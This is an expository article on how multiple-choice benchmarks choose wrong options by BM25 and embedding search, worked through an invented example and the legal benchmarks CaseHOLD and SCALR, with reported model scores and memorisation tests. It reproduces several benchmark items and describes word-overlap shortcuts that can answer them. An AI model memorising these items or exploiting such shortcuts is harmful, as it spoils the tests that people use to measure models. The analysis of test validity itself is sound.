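# Multiple-choice benchmarks whose wrong options are found by word search and embedding search

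## How BM25 and embedding search pick wrong options

A multiple-choice benchmark is a set of questions with fixed answer options, which researchers use to measure what a language model knows or can work out. Grading is easy because a program only has to compare the model's choices with an answer sheet, but the meaning of the score depends heavily on the wrong options. Writing thousands of good ones by hand is slow, so designers often take them from a large pool of existing texts, using two standard search methods. BM25 ranks texts by the query words they contain. Embedding search uses a neural network to rank texts by how close their meaning is to the query's.

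*Distractor Generation in Multiple-Choice Tasks*, a 2024 survey by Alhazmi, Sheng and colleagues, includes an example from SciQ, a collection of school science questions: "What eye part allows light to enter?" The options are pupil, iris, retina and eyelid. If the three wrong options were replaced with random dictionary words, such as copper, Tuesday and violin, a test-taker who knew only that the pupil is part of the eye would answer correctly. The original options prevent this because they are all parts of the eye.

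The stem is the question or the passage it asks about. The key is the option that the answer sheet gives as correct, here "Pupil", and the other three options are distractors. A hard distractor is one that a designer chose because it resembles the key or the stem. Search is useful for the many benchmarks whose options are whole sentences or paragraphs, because a pool of a hundred thousand sentences probably contains one that resembles the key.

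### Chance level and the correction for guessing

A model that picks blindly among k options is right once in k tries. This rate, 1/k, is the chance level: 25% with four options, 10% with ten. To compare tests with different numbers of options, researchers rescale accuracy so that blind guessing scores 0 and a perfect paper scores 1:

corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A model with 70% accuracy on four-option items gets a chance-corrected score of (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. With ten options, the same accuracy gives 0.67. *None of the Others* (2025), a study of memorisation in language models, uses this formula under the name Cohen's kappa. A score below zero means that the model did worse than blind guessing. The lowest possible score depends on the number of options and is −1/2 for three options and −1/3 for four. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on the audiovisual arts, applies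 the correction to each question separately because the number of options varies.

School examiners used the same correction long before anyone tested a language model. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives it as R − W/(C − 1), with R right answers, W wrong answers and C choices per item. A pupil with 25 right, 12 wrong and 13 blank on a five-choice test gets 25 − 12/4 = 22. If nobody leaves a blank, dividing by the number of items gives a − (1 − a)/(k − 1) for accuracy a and k choices, which simplifies to the formula above, (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

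Frary calls "correction for guessing" a misnomer because the formula assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses among all the options, when real test-takers rule some out first. In Frary's example, an examinee knows none of the answers to 15 four-choice items but can rule out one wrong option on each. Guessing among the remaining three yields 5 right and 10 wrong on average, and the corrected score is still 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points. Random distractors make this far worse. A model that can dismiss two of three distractors as off topic, and then guesses between the remaining options, averages 50% accuracy and a corrected score of 0.33 without knowing a single answer, and a model that can dismiss all three gets a perfect score.

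Correcting for guessing cannot repair an item with bad options, and it does little to change how models rank. When every test-taker answers every item and k is fixed, the corrected score is plain accuracy rescaled and shifted. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried several scoring schemes from education on 31 language models. Under negative marking, a model can abstain, and a wrong answer among n options loses 1/(n − 1) points, so a blind guess is worth zero on average. This ranked the models much as plain accuracy did. The ranking changed more under elimination scoring, where the model lists every option it believes to be wrong. This suggests that models differ in how well they handle distractors in ways that plain accuracy does not show.

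### BM25 and TF-IDF

BM25 treats a text as a bag of words and ignores their order. Given a query and a pool of candidate texts, it scores each text by adding up a contribution from every query word that the text contains:

BM25 score = sum over query words of idf × tf × (k1 + 1) / (tf + k1 × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg))

Here tf, the term frequency, is the number of times the word occurs in the candidate text, L is the length of that text in words, and Lavg is the average length in the pool. The designer chooses the constants k1 and b. *Off the Beaten Path* (2016), a study of nearest-neighbour search, uses k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025), which describes a search-based teaching assistant, gives 1.5 as the typical k1 and the same b.

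The factor idf, the inverse document frequency, makes rare words count for more. If the pool holds N texts and n of them contain the word, then

idf = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

A word that occurs in nearly every text does little to distinguish them, so its idf is close to zero. The 1 inside the logarithm matters in a small pool. Some versions of BM25 leave it out, which gives a negative weight to any word found in more than half of the texts. In a pool of six, a word that occurs in four would have an idf of ln(2.5/4.5) = −0.59, and a candidate would lose points for sharing it with the query. With the 1 included, the idf is 0.44.

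The constant k1 controls saturation, the effect by which each repeat of a word adds less to the score than the one before. In a text of average length, with k1 = 1.2, one occurrence multiplies the idf by 1, two by 1.375 and three by about 1.57. The multiplier always stays below k1 + 1, here 2.2, so a text cannot reach the top of the ranking just by repeating one query word.

The parameter b controls how much BM25 adjusts for text length. A long text contains more words and so matches more queries by accident. With b = 0 the formula ignores length, and with b = 1 it adjusts for it fully. The usual values lie in between because texts can be long for different reasons. If a text is wordy, an extra occurrence of a query word means little, but if it covers more ground, the extra occurrence may mean something. At b = 0.75, a single match in a text of twice the average length adds 0.71 times the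 word's idf to the score instead of the full idf.

TF-IDF, the older scheme, also multiplies a word's count by its idf, but it puts no ceiling on the count. Each text becomes a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary, and the search compares two lists by their cosine, a measure of the angle between them (the next part gives the formula). The cosine adjusts for length by dividing by the magnitude of each list, so every unmatched word in a candidate lowers its score. It is also symmetrical and runs from 0 to 1 for word counts. A BM25 score depends on which text is the query and has no fixed maximum, so it is hard to set a cut-off that works for every item. *Off the Beaten Path* addresses this by dividing each score by the sum of the query's idf values.

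### Embeddings and nearest neighbours

Neither formula can connect "bank" with "lender". A designer needs an encoder for that, a neural network that turns a text into an embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. A splitter first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network produces one list of numbers per token and adjusts each list based on the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". A pooling step then merges these lists into one. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), which adapted the language model BERT to produce embeddings, tried three ways of pooling: taking the output of a special token that stands for the whole text, taking the largest value in each position, and taking the average in each position, which is its default.

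An encoder must be trained to place texts of similar meaning close together, because pooling alone does not guarantee it. One method in *Sentence-BERT* trains the encoder on three sentences at a time: an anchor, a sentence that belongs with it, and one that does not. Training adjusts the network until the anchor is closer to the matching sentence than to the other one by at least a set margin. Similarity therefore depends on which sentences were treated as similar in training, and two encoders can give the same pair of sentences different scores.

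The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u1v1 + u2v2 + … + udvd) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the lists position by position and adds up the products. Below it, ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For u = (1, 2, 2) and v = (2, 1, 2), the products add up to 8 and both lengths are 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. Lists that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and lists at right angles have a cosine of 0. Real embeddings contain many more numbers. The encoder in *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* (2026), a study of search in legal, medical, patent and financial text, produces 1,024 for each text.

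Nearest-neighbour search encodes every text in the pool once and stores the embeddings. It then encodes the query, computes its similarity to each stored embedding, and returns the K texts with the highest values. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, write this as a top-K selection under a similarity function, which can be a cosine, an inner product (the numerator of the cosine formula) or BM25. In this formulation, word search and embedding search differ only in the similarity function. Designers compared embeddings of single words for years before they compared embeddings of sentences. Alhazmi and colleagues list several systems that chose distractors by the cosine between word vectors, which are embeddings that give each word the same list of numbers in every context.

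### Six sentences, ranked twice

An invented item shows how much BM25 and embedding search can disagree. The stem is: "Harland Savings kept its Mill Street office open from nine to five until the last day. Hardly anyone came in, and in October the company locked the doors for good. What happened on Mill Street?" The key is "The bank closed the branch because customers stayed away." The designer searches a pool of six sentences, using the key as the query.

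| Sentence in the pool | Words shared with the key | BM25 | Cosine (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fallen branch closed the muddy path along the river bank. | branch, closed, bank | 3.37 | 0.33 |
| The bank hired a manager from a rival bank to run the branch. | bank (twice), branch | 2.32 | 0.61 |
| Customers complained about the rising price of bread. | customers | 1.65 | 0.38 |
| The lender shortened its opening hours as visits by clients fell. | none | 0 | 0.74 |
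| Salt lowers the freezing point of water. | none | 0 | 0.06 |
| A violin has four strings tuned in fifths. | none | 0 | 0.04 |

The BM25 scores come from the formula with k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75, after leaving out function words such as "the", "its" and "because". Six query words remain: "bank", "closed", "branch", "customers", "stayed" and "away". "Bank" and "branch" each occur in two of the six sentences, so each has an idf of ln(1 + 4.5/2.5) = ln 2.8 = 1.030. "Closed" and "customers" each occur in one, so each has an idf of ln(1 + 5.5/1.5) = ln 4.667 = 1.540. No sentence contains "stayed" or "away", so they add nothing to the scores.

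The sentences about the path, the manager and the opening hours have seven content words each, and the other three have five, so the average is six. The length term, k1 × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg), is 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 7/6) = 1.35 for a seven-word sentence and 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 5/6) = 1.05 for a five-word sentence.

The river-bank sentence contains three query words once each. Each word contributes 2.2 / (1 + 1.35) = 0.936 times its idf, so the sentence scores 0.936 × (1.030 + 1.030 + 1.540) = 3.37. In the sentence about the manager, "bank" occurs twice and contributes 4.4 / (2 + 1.35) = 1.313 times its idf, or 1.352. "Branch" adds 0.936 × 1.030 = 0.964, for a total of 2.32. The bread sentence is shorter and has one match, so it scores 2.2 / (1 + 1.05) × 1.540 = 1.65. The remaining three sentences share no content word with the key and score zero.

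TF-IDF with cosine similarity ranks this pool in the same order. If we keep the same idf values and drop the two query words that don't appear in the pool, the similarities are 0.46 for the river bank, 0.32 for the manager and 0.26 for the bread.

The numbers in the embedding column are illustrative and don't come from a real encoder, but their order is what one would expect from an encoder that works, with the shortened opening hours first, the new manager second, and the river bank much lower. BM25 ranks a sentence about a fallen tree first, while embedding search ranks it fourth. The sentence about opening hours, which embedding search ranks first, gets the same BM25 score as the sentence about the violin.

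A test-taker can reject the river-bank sentence just by noticing that the passage is about a company, whatever words the option shares with the key. Rejecting the opening hours requires having read that the office stayed open from nine to five until the last day. A model that fails only on options like the river bank is probably relying on shared words, and one that fails only on options like the opening hours is probably relying on topic. This is why some benchmarks, including the rebus-puzzle benchmark COLUMBUS, combine the two measures.

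Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of search on a related task, finding worked examples to include in a model's prompt. The examples came from ProntoQA, a set of solved logic problems, and the models were tested on another kind of puzzle, Logical Deduction. With examples found by BM25, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 19.7 points lower than with no examples. With examples found by embedding search, it scored 2.0 points higher. The largest model in the family, with 27 billion parameters, gained 6.3 points with BM25 and 10.3 with embedding search. Worked examples are not distractors, but the pool and the models were the same for both searches, so the gap must come from what each search returned.

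### From hard negatives to a mining pipeline

Mining near misses comes from training dense retrievers, the encoders behind embedding search. Training shows the encoder a query, a passage that answers it and some passages that do not, known as negatives, and moves the answer closer to the query and the negatives away. Random negatives soon stop being useful, because the encoder can already tell them from the answer. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) therefore added "hard" negatives, passages with a high BM25 score for the question that do not contain the answer. In *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) report the gains on MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark. Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of the first right passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten, and the scores are averaged. The average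 is 0.261 with negatives borrowed at random from other queries, 0.299 with BM25 negatives and 0.330 with negatives that the retriever finds for itself during training. They also warn that BM25 negatives can bias a retriever towards word cues and leave out misleading passages that use different words, as BM25 missed the opening hours above.

Benchmark designers adopted the method with little change. A bad distractor in a test item does more harm than one bad negative among a million training examples, because it penalises models that answer correctly. Most of the steps below are meant to prevent this or to keep the mining from revealing the correct option.

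1. Choose the pool. Its texts should look like keys in length and style, or a model can spot the odd one out. *QASC* (2019), a set of science questions, takes its distractors from the correct answers to other questions and keeps only those within two tokens of the key's length and within 50% of its character count. *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* uses pools of at least 50,000 clauses of 8 to 30 words, and warns that adding paragraphs to a pool of sentences swamps the embedding distances with noise. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a benchmark on images of cells, builds its pool from wrong answers that models gave when they saw the same question without options.

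2. Choose the query text. The designer can search with the stem, with the key or with both. Searching with the key finds texts that resemble the right answer, and searching with the stem finds texts that sound like a reply to the question. In the Mill Street item the choice is drastic. With the stem as the query, BM25 gives all six sentences a score of zero, since none shares a content word with the passage. Add a routine that reduces "opening" to "open", as many search programs do, and the sentence about opening hours jumps to first place. Retrieval researchers face the same decision, and Wischounig and colleagues describe a variant of BM25 mining that searches with the correct passage in place of the question, to find texts that are easier to confuse with the answer.

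3. Rank the pool and keep the top few. A pipeline can chain several rankers. Dinzinger, Topi and colleagues (2026), in *WebFAQ 2.0*, fetch the top 200 candidates for each question with BM25 and then rescore them with a cross-encoder, a slower network that reads the question and a candidate together and estimates how well they match. *QASC* ranks with a trained test-taker: a BERT model scores every candidate as if it were an answer, and the 30 that fool it most survive. Some random distractors are worth keeping too, because without them nobody can tell how much of a low score the ranking caused. *MUDDLE* (2026), which tests how well models read a document among other documents, runs the same 270 questions with the source alone, with two or four similar documents beside it, and with two or four random ones.

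4. Drop near-duplicates. The text most similar to the key is often the key again, with a comma moved. A simple guard is Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. *MUDDLE* rejects any document with an overlap of 0.45 or more with its source. The river-bank sentence shares three of ten content words with the key, an overlap of 0.30, and would pass. Duplicates elsewhere in the data do damage as well: in an early experiment on legal text, *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* found that 22% of the cases were exact copies, which had pushed up a top-ten retrieval score by 16 points. Looser copies are harder to catch. Dinzinger and colleagues gave up filtering near-duplicate questions by embedding similarity because they found no good threshold, and built their test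 sets from one question per website instead.

5. Filter for correctness. Word overlap offers no protection against a paraphrase. "The lender shut its local office for want of clients" has no content word in common with the key and is just as right. This is the weak point of embedding search in particular, since a better encoder puts such sentences nearer the top, and some false negatives (options marked wrong that are in fact right) get through most filters. *QASC* deals with the danger before ranking, by taking candidates only from the 300 questions whose underlying facts overlap least with the question at hand. Dinzinger and colleagues discard candidates that the cross-encoder scores above 0.9, as probable right answers, and those below 0.1, as too easy. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), on questions for training models by reinforcement learning, has a language model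 compare each distractor with the key and reject it only if the two are identical in meaning. That test is too narrow. "The Mill Street office is no longer open" differs from the key, because it gives no reason, so it would stay in as a distractor, and it is true. Asking whether the option answers the stem would catch it. *MUDDLE* adds a human check after its model-assisted review.

6. Shuffle the options. If the program that assembles the item always writes the key first, a model can learn the position. *OmniVCBench* first has a language model rewrite the distractors to match the key in syntax, detail and length without repairing the error in them. A reviewer picks five that are wrong, relevant and distinct from one another, and the program puts them and the key in random order under the letters A to F. Three annotators then have to approve the item unanimously.

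## CaseHOLD and SCALR: court holdings matched on wording

American court opinions contain the raw material for such a pipeline. When judges cite an earlier case, they often add a one-sentence summary in brackets that begins with the word "holding". A holding is the legal rule that a court applied to the facts of a case. Later courts treat it as precedent, and first-year law students practise finding and restating holdings.

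Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Pretraining Help?*, used these summaries to build CaseHOLD, a set of 53,137 five-option items. They wanted to know whether a language model gains from training on legal text, and existing legal tests were too easy to show a difference. They took a tenth of the US decisions since 1965 in Harvard's case law archive, extracted the "holding" summaries that followed citations, and replaced each one with a placeholder. The surrounding text, averaging 136 words, is the stem, and the judge's summary is the key. They didn't need to pay lawyers to label examples, because the judge had already matched the cited case to the argument.

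### Searching with the key

To choose distractors, Zheng and colleagues used TF-IDF to compare each correct holding with the others in the pool and took the four most similar. They excluded any holding with a similarity above 0.75 because they thought a test-taker could not tell it from the correct one. A program then shuffled the five options.

In one item, the plaintiffs are suing over the unauthorised use of a restaurant name. The judge finds that they have adequately alleged harm to the public because consumers were likely to be confused, and cites *CommScope v. CommScope* in support. The correct option is the holding that the plaintiff in that case stated a claim under section 349, New York's law against deceptive business practices, by alleging that the defendant registered a company name confusingly similar to the CommScope trademark. In the wrong options, one plaintiff states a claim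 over insurance that the government failed to buy, another states a claim for tortious interference, a third fails to state a claim for inducement to breach a contract, and a fourth states a claim in his individual capacity.

All four distractors share "plaintiff", "stated" and "claim" with the correct answer, so the search worked as intended. But the passage is about names and confused customers, and none of the distractors is on that subject. "CommScope" also appears in the citation and the correct answer but in none of the distractors, so a program with no legal knowledge can answer this item by picking the option that repeats a name from the passage.

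Searching with the key has this weakness in general, because the distractors it finds need not resemble the stem at all. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, prints another CaseHOLD item in which the passage is about the Coast Guard stopping and searching ships. Every option concerns the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, so "fourth amendment" is no help in choosing between them. The key is the only option that contains "high seas" or "suspicion", and the passage contains both. All eight models in Arvin's study got it right. (Mining every distractor from the key also leaves a cue in the options themselves, since the key is the one that the others were chosen to resemble.)

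The limit of 0.75 matters less than one might expect, because a typical CaseHOLD distractor is far from being a near-copy of its key. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, puts the average similarity between the distractors and their keys at 0.30. In the Mill Street example, the sentence about the bank's new manager had a TF-IDF similarity of 0.32 to the key, and the two are easy to tell apart. The comparison is rough because the weights depend on the pool.

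Where the limit does apply, it can remove good distractors. Suppose the key is "holding that the plaintiff stated a claim for breach of contract" and the pool contains "holding that the plaintiff had not stated a claim for breach of contract". The two share all five content words. Even if "not" weighs as much as each of the others, their cosine is √(5/6), or 0.91, so the rule discards the candidate as indistinguishable from the key, although its legal meaning is the opposite. For a passage that supports only one of the two outcomes, it would have been an excellent distractor, because a model could not rule it out by counting words.

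The limit also lets through some options that are right. Judges cite important cases repeatedly, and each may summarise the holding in different words. If another judge's summary of the same case shares half its wording with the key, it ranks high in the search, passes the limit, and enters the item as a false negative. Zheng and colleagues describe no rule against this. Moving the limit would not solve the problem, because word overlap cannot distinguish a paraphrase from a contradiction. Embedding similarity needs its own limit on a different scale, such as the 0.8 in *LAR-ECHR* (2024), a benchmark of arguments from human rights cases.

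### Searching with the question

SCALR, the Supreme Court Assessment of Legal Reasoning, also uses holdings as options but finds its distractors with a different query. Faiz Surani and Varun Iyer built its 571 items for *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tests by many contributors. When the US Supreme Court agrees to hear a case, it publishes the question it will decide, known as the question presented. In SCALR that question is the stem, and the test-taker must choose the holding that answers it. The distractors are the four other holdings in the pool with the highest TF-IDF similarity to the question, and the search doesn't use the key.

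This closes the gap in the CommScope item. A distractor now has to resemble the stem, and it may well resemble it more than the key does. The example in *LegalBench* comes from *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion*, a 2011 case about customers who had agreed to settle disputes by arbitration. The question presented was, roughly, whether the Federal Arbitration Act stops states from enforcing such agreements only if they allow class-wide arbitration, in which many customers bring a claim together. A count of the content words that each option shares with the question gives this:

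| Option, in paraphrase | Same word in the question | Same word after removing endings |
|---|---|---|
| The act requires courts to enforce the agreement even if a state rule would keep the claim out of arbitration | 4 (parties, claims, arbitration, agreement) | 6 (adds enforce, state) |
| Courts have no discretion and must send the parties to arbitration if they signed an agreement | 4 (arbitration, act, parties, agreement) | 4 |
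| Class arbitration is so different that courts cannot presume the parties consented to it | 3 (class, arbitration, parties) | 3 |
| **Key:** The act overrides a California law requiring classwide arbitration | 1 (arbitration) | 4 (adds preempt, enforce, agreement) |
| Courts decide challenges to the arbitration clause, and arbitrators decide challenges to the whole contract | 3 (federal, arbitration, act) | 3 |

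The counts use the original wording of the options and treat "class-wide" in the question as two words, so the key's "classwide" does not match it. The key ranks last when only exact words count. Removing word endings helps the key, but the option about state rules still ranks first. That option is also close to the key in substance, because in both, federal law overrides state law. To reject it, a reader has to notice that the question is about making class procedures a condition of enforcement.

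Surani and Iyer took more care than the CaseHOLD designers to avoid distractors that are right. They kept only one summary per case, so a second description of the same ruling cannot appear among the options. They left out lower-court holdings because an appeals court and the Supreme Court may rule on the same issue in the same dispute. They used only cases with a single question presented, and removed questions that nobody could answer without knowing a particular case, such as whether the Court should overrule *Harris v. United States*. For each case they chose the longest available summary, which is more likely to have enough detail to answer the question. They did this for both correct answers and distractors, so length should not reveal which option is correct.

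Searching with the stem has its own drawback. The distractors are the four holdings in the pool, apart from the key, that best match the question. A solver that always picks the option with the highest TF-IDF similarity to the question is therefore right only if the key beats every other holding in the pool. Having five options instead of hundreds doesn't help it. Hazy Research's *scalr*, the task's page on a Stanford laboratory's website, gives the score of a TF-IDF solver as 27.9% on a test set of 172 questions. If the solver used the same word weights as the distractor search, the key was the best match in the pool for 48 questions.

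In the other 124 questions, a key that ranks second, third or fourth in the pool is neither the most nor the least similar of the five options to the question. A key that ranks fifth or lower, even 300th, is the least similar. A solver that always picks the least similar option would therefore get every question right where the key ranks fifth or lower. Its score could be as high as 72.1%, but the published results do not show how close it comes. A model given a single worked example would probably not pick up this pattern, but one trained on hundreds of SCALR items might, and it would then look like a model that had learned not to rely on word overlap.

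Searching for distractors with the key therefore leaves a possible shortcut, which is to pick the option that best matches the stem, while searching with the stem may let solvers pick the option that matches it least. Taking two distractors from each search would weaken both shortcuts. Designers could also publish the scores of two trivial solvers, one that picks the option that shares the most words with the stem and one that picks the option that shares the fewest.

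### Scores from 2021 to 2026

CaseHOLD was hard for the models of its time. Zheng and colleagues report macro F1, which averages a measure of precision and recall over the five answer positions. Demir found that it stays within 0.002 of accuracy on this benchmark. A BiLSTM, an older kind of neural network, scored 0.399, against a chance level of 0.20. BERT, trained on books and Wikipedia, scored 0.613, and 0.623 after twice as much training. A version of BERT also trained on court decisions scored 0.680, and one trained only on court decisions, with a vocabulary of legal terms, scored 0.695. Corrected for guessing, these scores range from 0.25 to 0.62. A law student scored 0.94, but on a pilot version that may have used a different similarity limit.

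For SCALR, Hazy Research lists three embedding models that chose the option nearest to the question. They scored 44.2%, 46.5% and 50.0%. The best one had also been trained on CaseHOLD, which raised its score by 3.5 points, or six questions. GPT-3.5 scored 64.0% and the first version of GPT-4 scored 81.4%. The human score was 86.0% (43 of 50 questions), with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it does not establish that people were better than GPT-4 even in 2023.

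Arvin ran eight general-purpose models on the 5,314 test items of CaseHOLD, with no training on the task. Larger models did better in each family, and GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.744, ahead of every model in the 2021 paper. All eight gave the same answer on 2,165 items, and that answer was right 92.1% of the time. On the other 171 or so, they agreed on an option that the answer sheet marks as wrong. Some of these are surely shared mistakes, but these are the items to check for false negatives in CaseHOLD.

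One of Arvin's items has a different defect. The passage concerns AT&T's charges, and the models split over three of the five options. One option reads "holding that the doctrine does not apply in such circumstances," and another says the court held "the same" for other plaintiffs. Both made sense in the original text, but in a list of options these phrases no longer refer to anything, and a test-taker can only guess which doctrine and circumstances the judge meant.

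By October 2026 the best score was much closer to the law student's. In Demir's study, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 88.2% of the test items correctly. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the comparison, got 67.4%. The same model averaged 62.2% across five ways of prompting in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026). Prompting and other test conditions made a difference of five points, so they could also account for an effect of two or three points in a memorisation test.

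### Testing for memorised cases

CaseHOLD consists of public court opinions, which language models are trained on. Zheng and colleagues kept the test decisions out of their own training data, but they still worried that a model might react to "only a key word (e.g., case name)" in the passage. When they cut each passage to its first 20 words, the legally trained model's advantage over BERT was about the same as at full length. That fits a key-word explanation, though the key word is probably not the cited case's name, which appears next to the gap near the end of the passage and so is usually missing from the first 20 words.

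Arvin tested whether GPT-4o was recalling what it knew about named cases. A language model rewrote every passage, replacing case names, dates, page numbers and courts with invented ones but leaving the legal argument unchanged. For example, *Harmon v. OKI Systems* became *Taylor v. XYZ Corp.* The median rewrite changed 91 characters, about a tenth of the passage. If GPT-4o had been relying on recall, the false names should have misled it, but its score fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same.

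Arvin's procedure changes names in the passage but not in the options, so in the CommScope item the passage no longer shares that name with the correct option. The rewriting removes two aids, recognition of the case and the repeated name, which together added less than two points to GPT-4o's score. Repeated names therefore can't explain much of that score. Shared legal terms such as "high seas" still could, because the rewriting leaves them in place. It also leaves about 90% of each passage unchanged, which might be enough for a model that had memorised the opinion word for word to recognise it.

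Demir repeated the rewriting on 406 items and added two further versions, one without the cited case's citation and one with only the citation and the five options. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88.7% on the originals, 85.5% with invented names, 83.5% with the citation removed and 74.4% with only the citation and options. GPT-4o-mini scored 34.7% on that last version, still well above chance.

These figures suggest that a strong model can find the correct option from the passage when the case is unfamiliar, and can often recall the holding when there is no passage. Demir concludes that models know much of the case law but don't depend on it, which seems right. However, the 74.4% probably overstates how much they know, because a model given only the citation *CommScope v. CommScope* can pick the option containing "CommScope" without having heard of the case. Separating memory from such matches would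 require replacing the names in the options as well, and running the options without a citation.

### When no option is right

A test-taker who knows that one of five options is correct needs only to pick the best one, but lawyers checking a citation have no such guarantee. Demir therefore replaced the correct holding with another real one in 1,670 of the 5,314 items, chosen at random. Each replacement was selected by CaseHOLD's own procedure, as the most similar holding by TF-IDF from another test item, up to the limit of 0.75. Demir also gave every item a sixth option, to the effect that none of the listed holdings is the one for which the passage cites the case. This option is correct in the 1,670 altered items and wrong in the other 3,644.

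Six of the models in the comparison are ordinary language models. The other four are "decision models", a type that appeared in September 2026. A decision model is built on a language model but returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer.

| Model | Type | Accuracy on original items | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when the key was there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
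| Jev | decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | text | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| d1-ultra | decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | text | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | text | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | text | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | text | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
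| GPT-4o-mini | text | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Eight of the ten models picked a holding in more than 40% of the altered items, which had no right answer. Accuracy on the original items is a poor guide to how often a model does this. Gemini and pplx-decider both scored 88% on the original items, but pplx-decider picked a wrong holding 50% more often on the altered ones. In a pilot run on 1,000 items, Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna how confident it was. Its stated confidence averaged 91% on the altered items where it picked a holding.

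The experiment doesn't establish that these models choose whichever option has the closest wording, because Demir counts how often a model picked some holding but, apart from one example, not which of the five it picked. In that example, a judge refuses, at a late stage, to introduce a remedy that looks better in hindsight. All five holdings contain the word "remedy", so that word can't explain the models' choice. All six text-writing models chose the replacement, a holding about remedies that a party did not pursue in time, which fits the judge's argument rather well. The models seem to have chosen it because it suits the meaning of the passage, but a holding that suits the passage isn't necessarily what the cited case held.

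The replacement's wording did not stand out in general either. Its average similarity to the removed key was 0.28, slightly below the 0.30 of the original distractors. Demir has published every model's answers, so anyone could rank the five holdings in each altered item by how many words they share with the passage, then count how often the models chose the top-ranked one. A result near 20% would rule out word matching, and one near 60% would be strong evidence for it.

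The decision models' probabilities also point to a problem with the threshold. In 89% of random pairs of one altered and one intact item, pplx-decider gives "none" a higher probability on the altered item. Its probabilities are thus fairly good at separating items that lack the right holding from those that contain it, but it still picks a holding when the right one is missing because "none" seldom has the highest probability. Changing the threshold so that it wrongly declines 4.2% of intact items instead of 1.8% raises the share of altered items it catches from 43.5% to 57.7%. Jev's low rate of wrong picks comes more from declining often than from telling altered and intact items apart, since it also declined a quarter of the intact items.

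Some of the picks counted as wrong may be defensible, because someone who has never read the cited case can't always tell from the passage that a well-fitting holding belongs to another case. Demir reports no human score on the altered items. All ten models are inexpensive, and those with a reasoning setting ran at the lowest level above none. Still, the experiment exposes a limit of the ordinary format. A model can score 88% on CaseHOLD by ranking five options well, yet still pick one in more than half of the cases where none is correct.

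### Whether the items require more than word matching

*LegalBench* claims that the poor results of simpler models on SCALR prove the task needs "a level of understanding beyond the word/synonym level". For the TF-IDF solver, this argument is close to circular, because its 27.9% results mainly from the rule for selecting distractors. The same solver might do far better on the same questions if the distractors were drawn at random, even though the questions would need no less understanding.

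The embedding models are better evidence because they were not used to choose the distractors and can connect synonyms. They still got at least half of the items wrong, so picking the holding nearest in meaning to the question fails on a good share of SCALR, at least with those encoders. GPT-4's score of 81.4% must come from something other than this kind of matching.

A model may do well on SCALR without legal reasoning. Surani and Iyer write on their project page, lexeme-dev's *SCALR*, that they meant to measure the understanding of legal language rather than memorised law, and they at first held back the data for fear that it would leak into training sets. But the rulings are public and much discussed. Butler, Butler and Malec (2025), in *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)*, reuse SCALR as a search test and describe the challenge as predicting important Supreme Court holdings,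 or at least being aware of them. A model that has memorised the outcome of *Concepcion* does not need to compare the options closely. Anonymising names, as Arvin did for CaseHOLD, would not help much here, because most of the question's content is the legal issue itself. Some prompts make the task even easier. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (2025), for example, has models select "the most relevant holding", which a good search engine could attempt.

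The case for CaseHOLD is weaker, because its distractors don't penalise a solver for matching the stem's words. Zheng and colleagues tested only neural networks, so their paper has no score for simple word overlap between passage and option. They read items that the legally trained model got right and BERT got wrong, and a few seemed to depend on real legal distinctions, such as "may" versus "must", or the signal "but see", which introduces a case that supports the opposite conclusion. But in a statistical test, such phrases did not predict which model would succeed.

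Demir's study also reports that the small legal BERT from 2021, trained on CaseHOLD's 42,509 training items, reached 75.7% on the original test, better than four of the six text-writing models, including Claude Haiku 5.5. BERT is far too small to know much case law or to reason through an unfamiliar dispute, but it is good at learning which kinds of words go together. That skill seems to be enough to answer three quarters of CaseHOLD. The remaining quarter is more interesting, and Gemini's 88.2% shows that a current model can answer about half of it.

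## LAR-ECHR: legal arguments matched on embedding similarity

Odysseas Chlapanis, Dimitrios Galanis and Ion Androutsopoulos used embedding search instead of TF-IDF to choose the wrong options for *LAR-ECHR*, a set of 403 four-option questions from the European Court of Human Rights. They presented the set at a workshop on legal language processing in November 2024.

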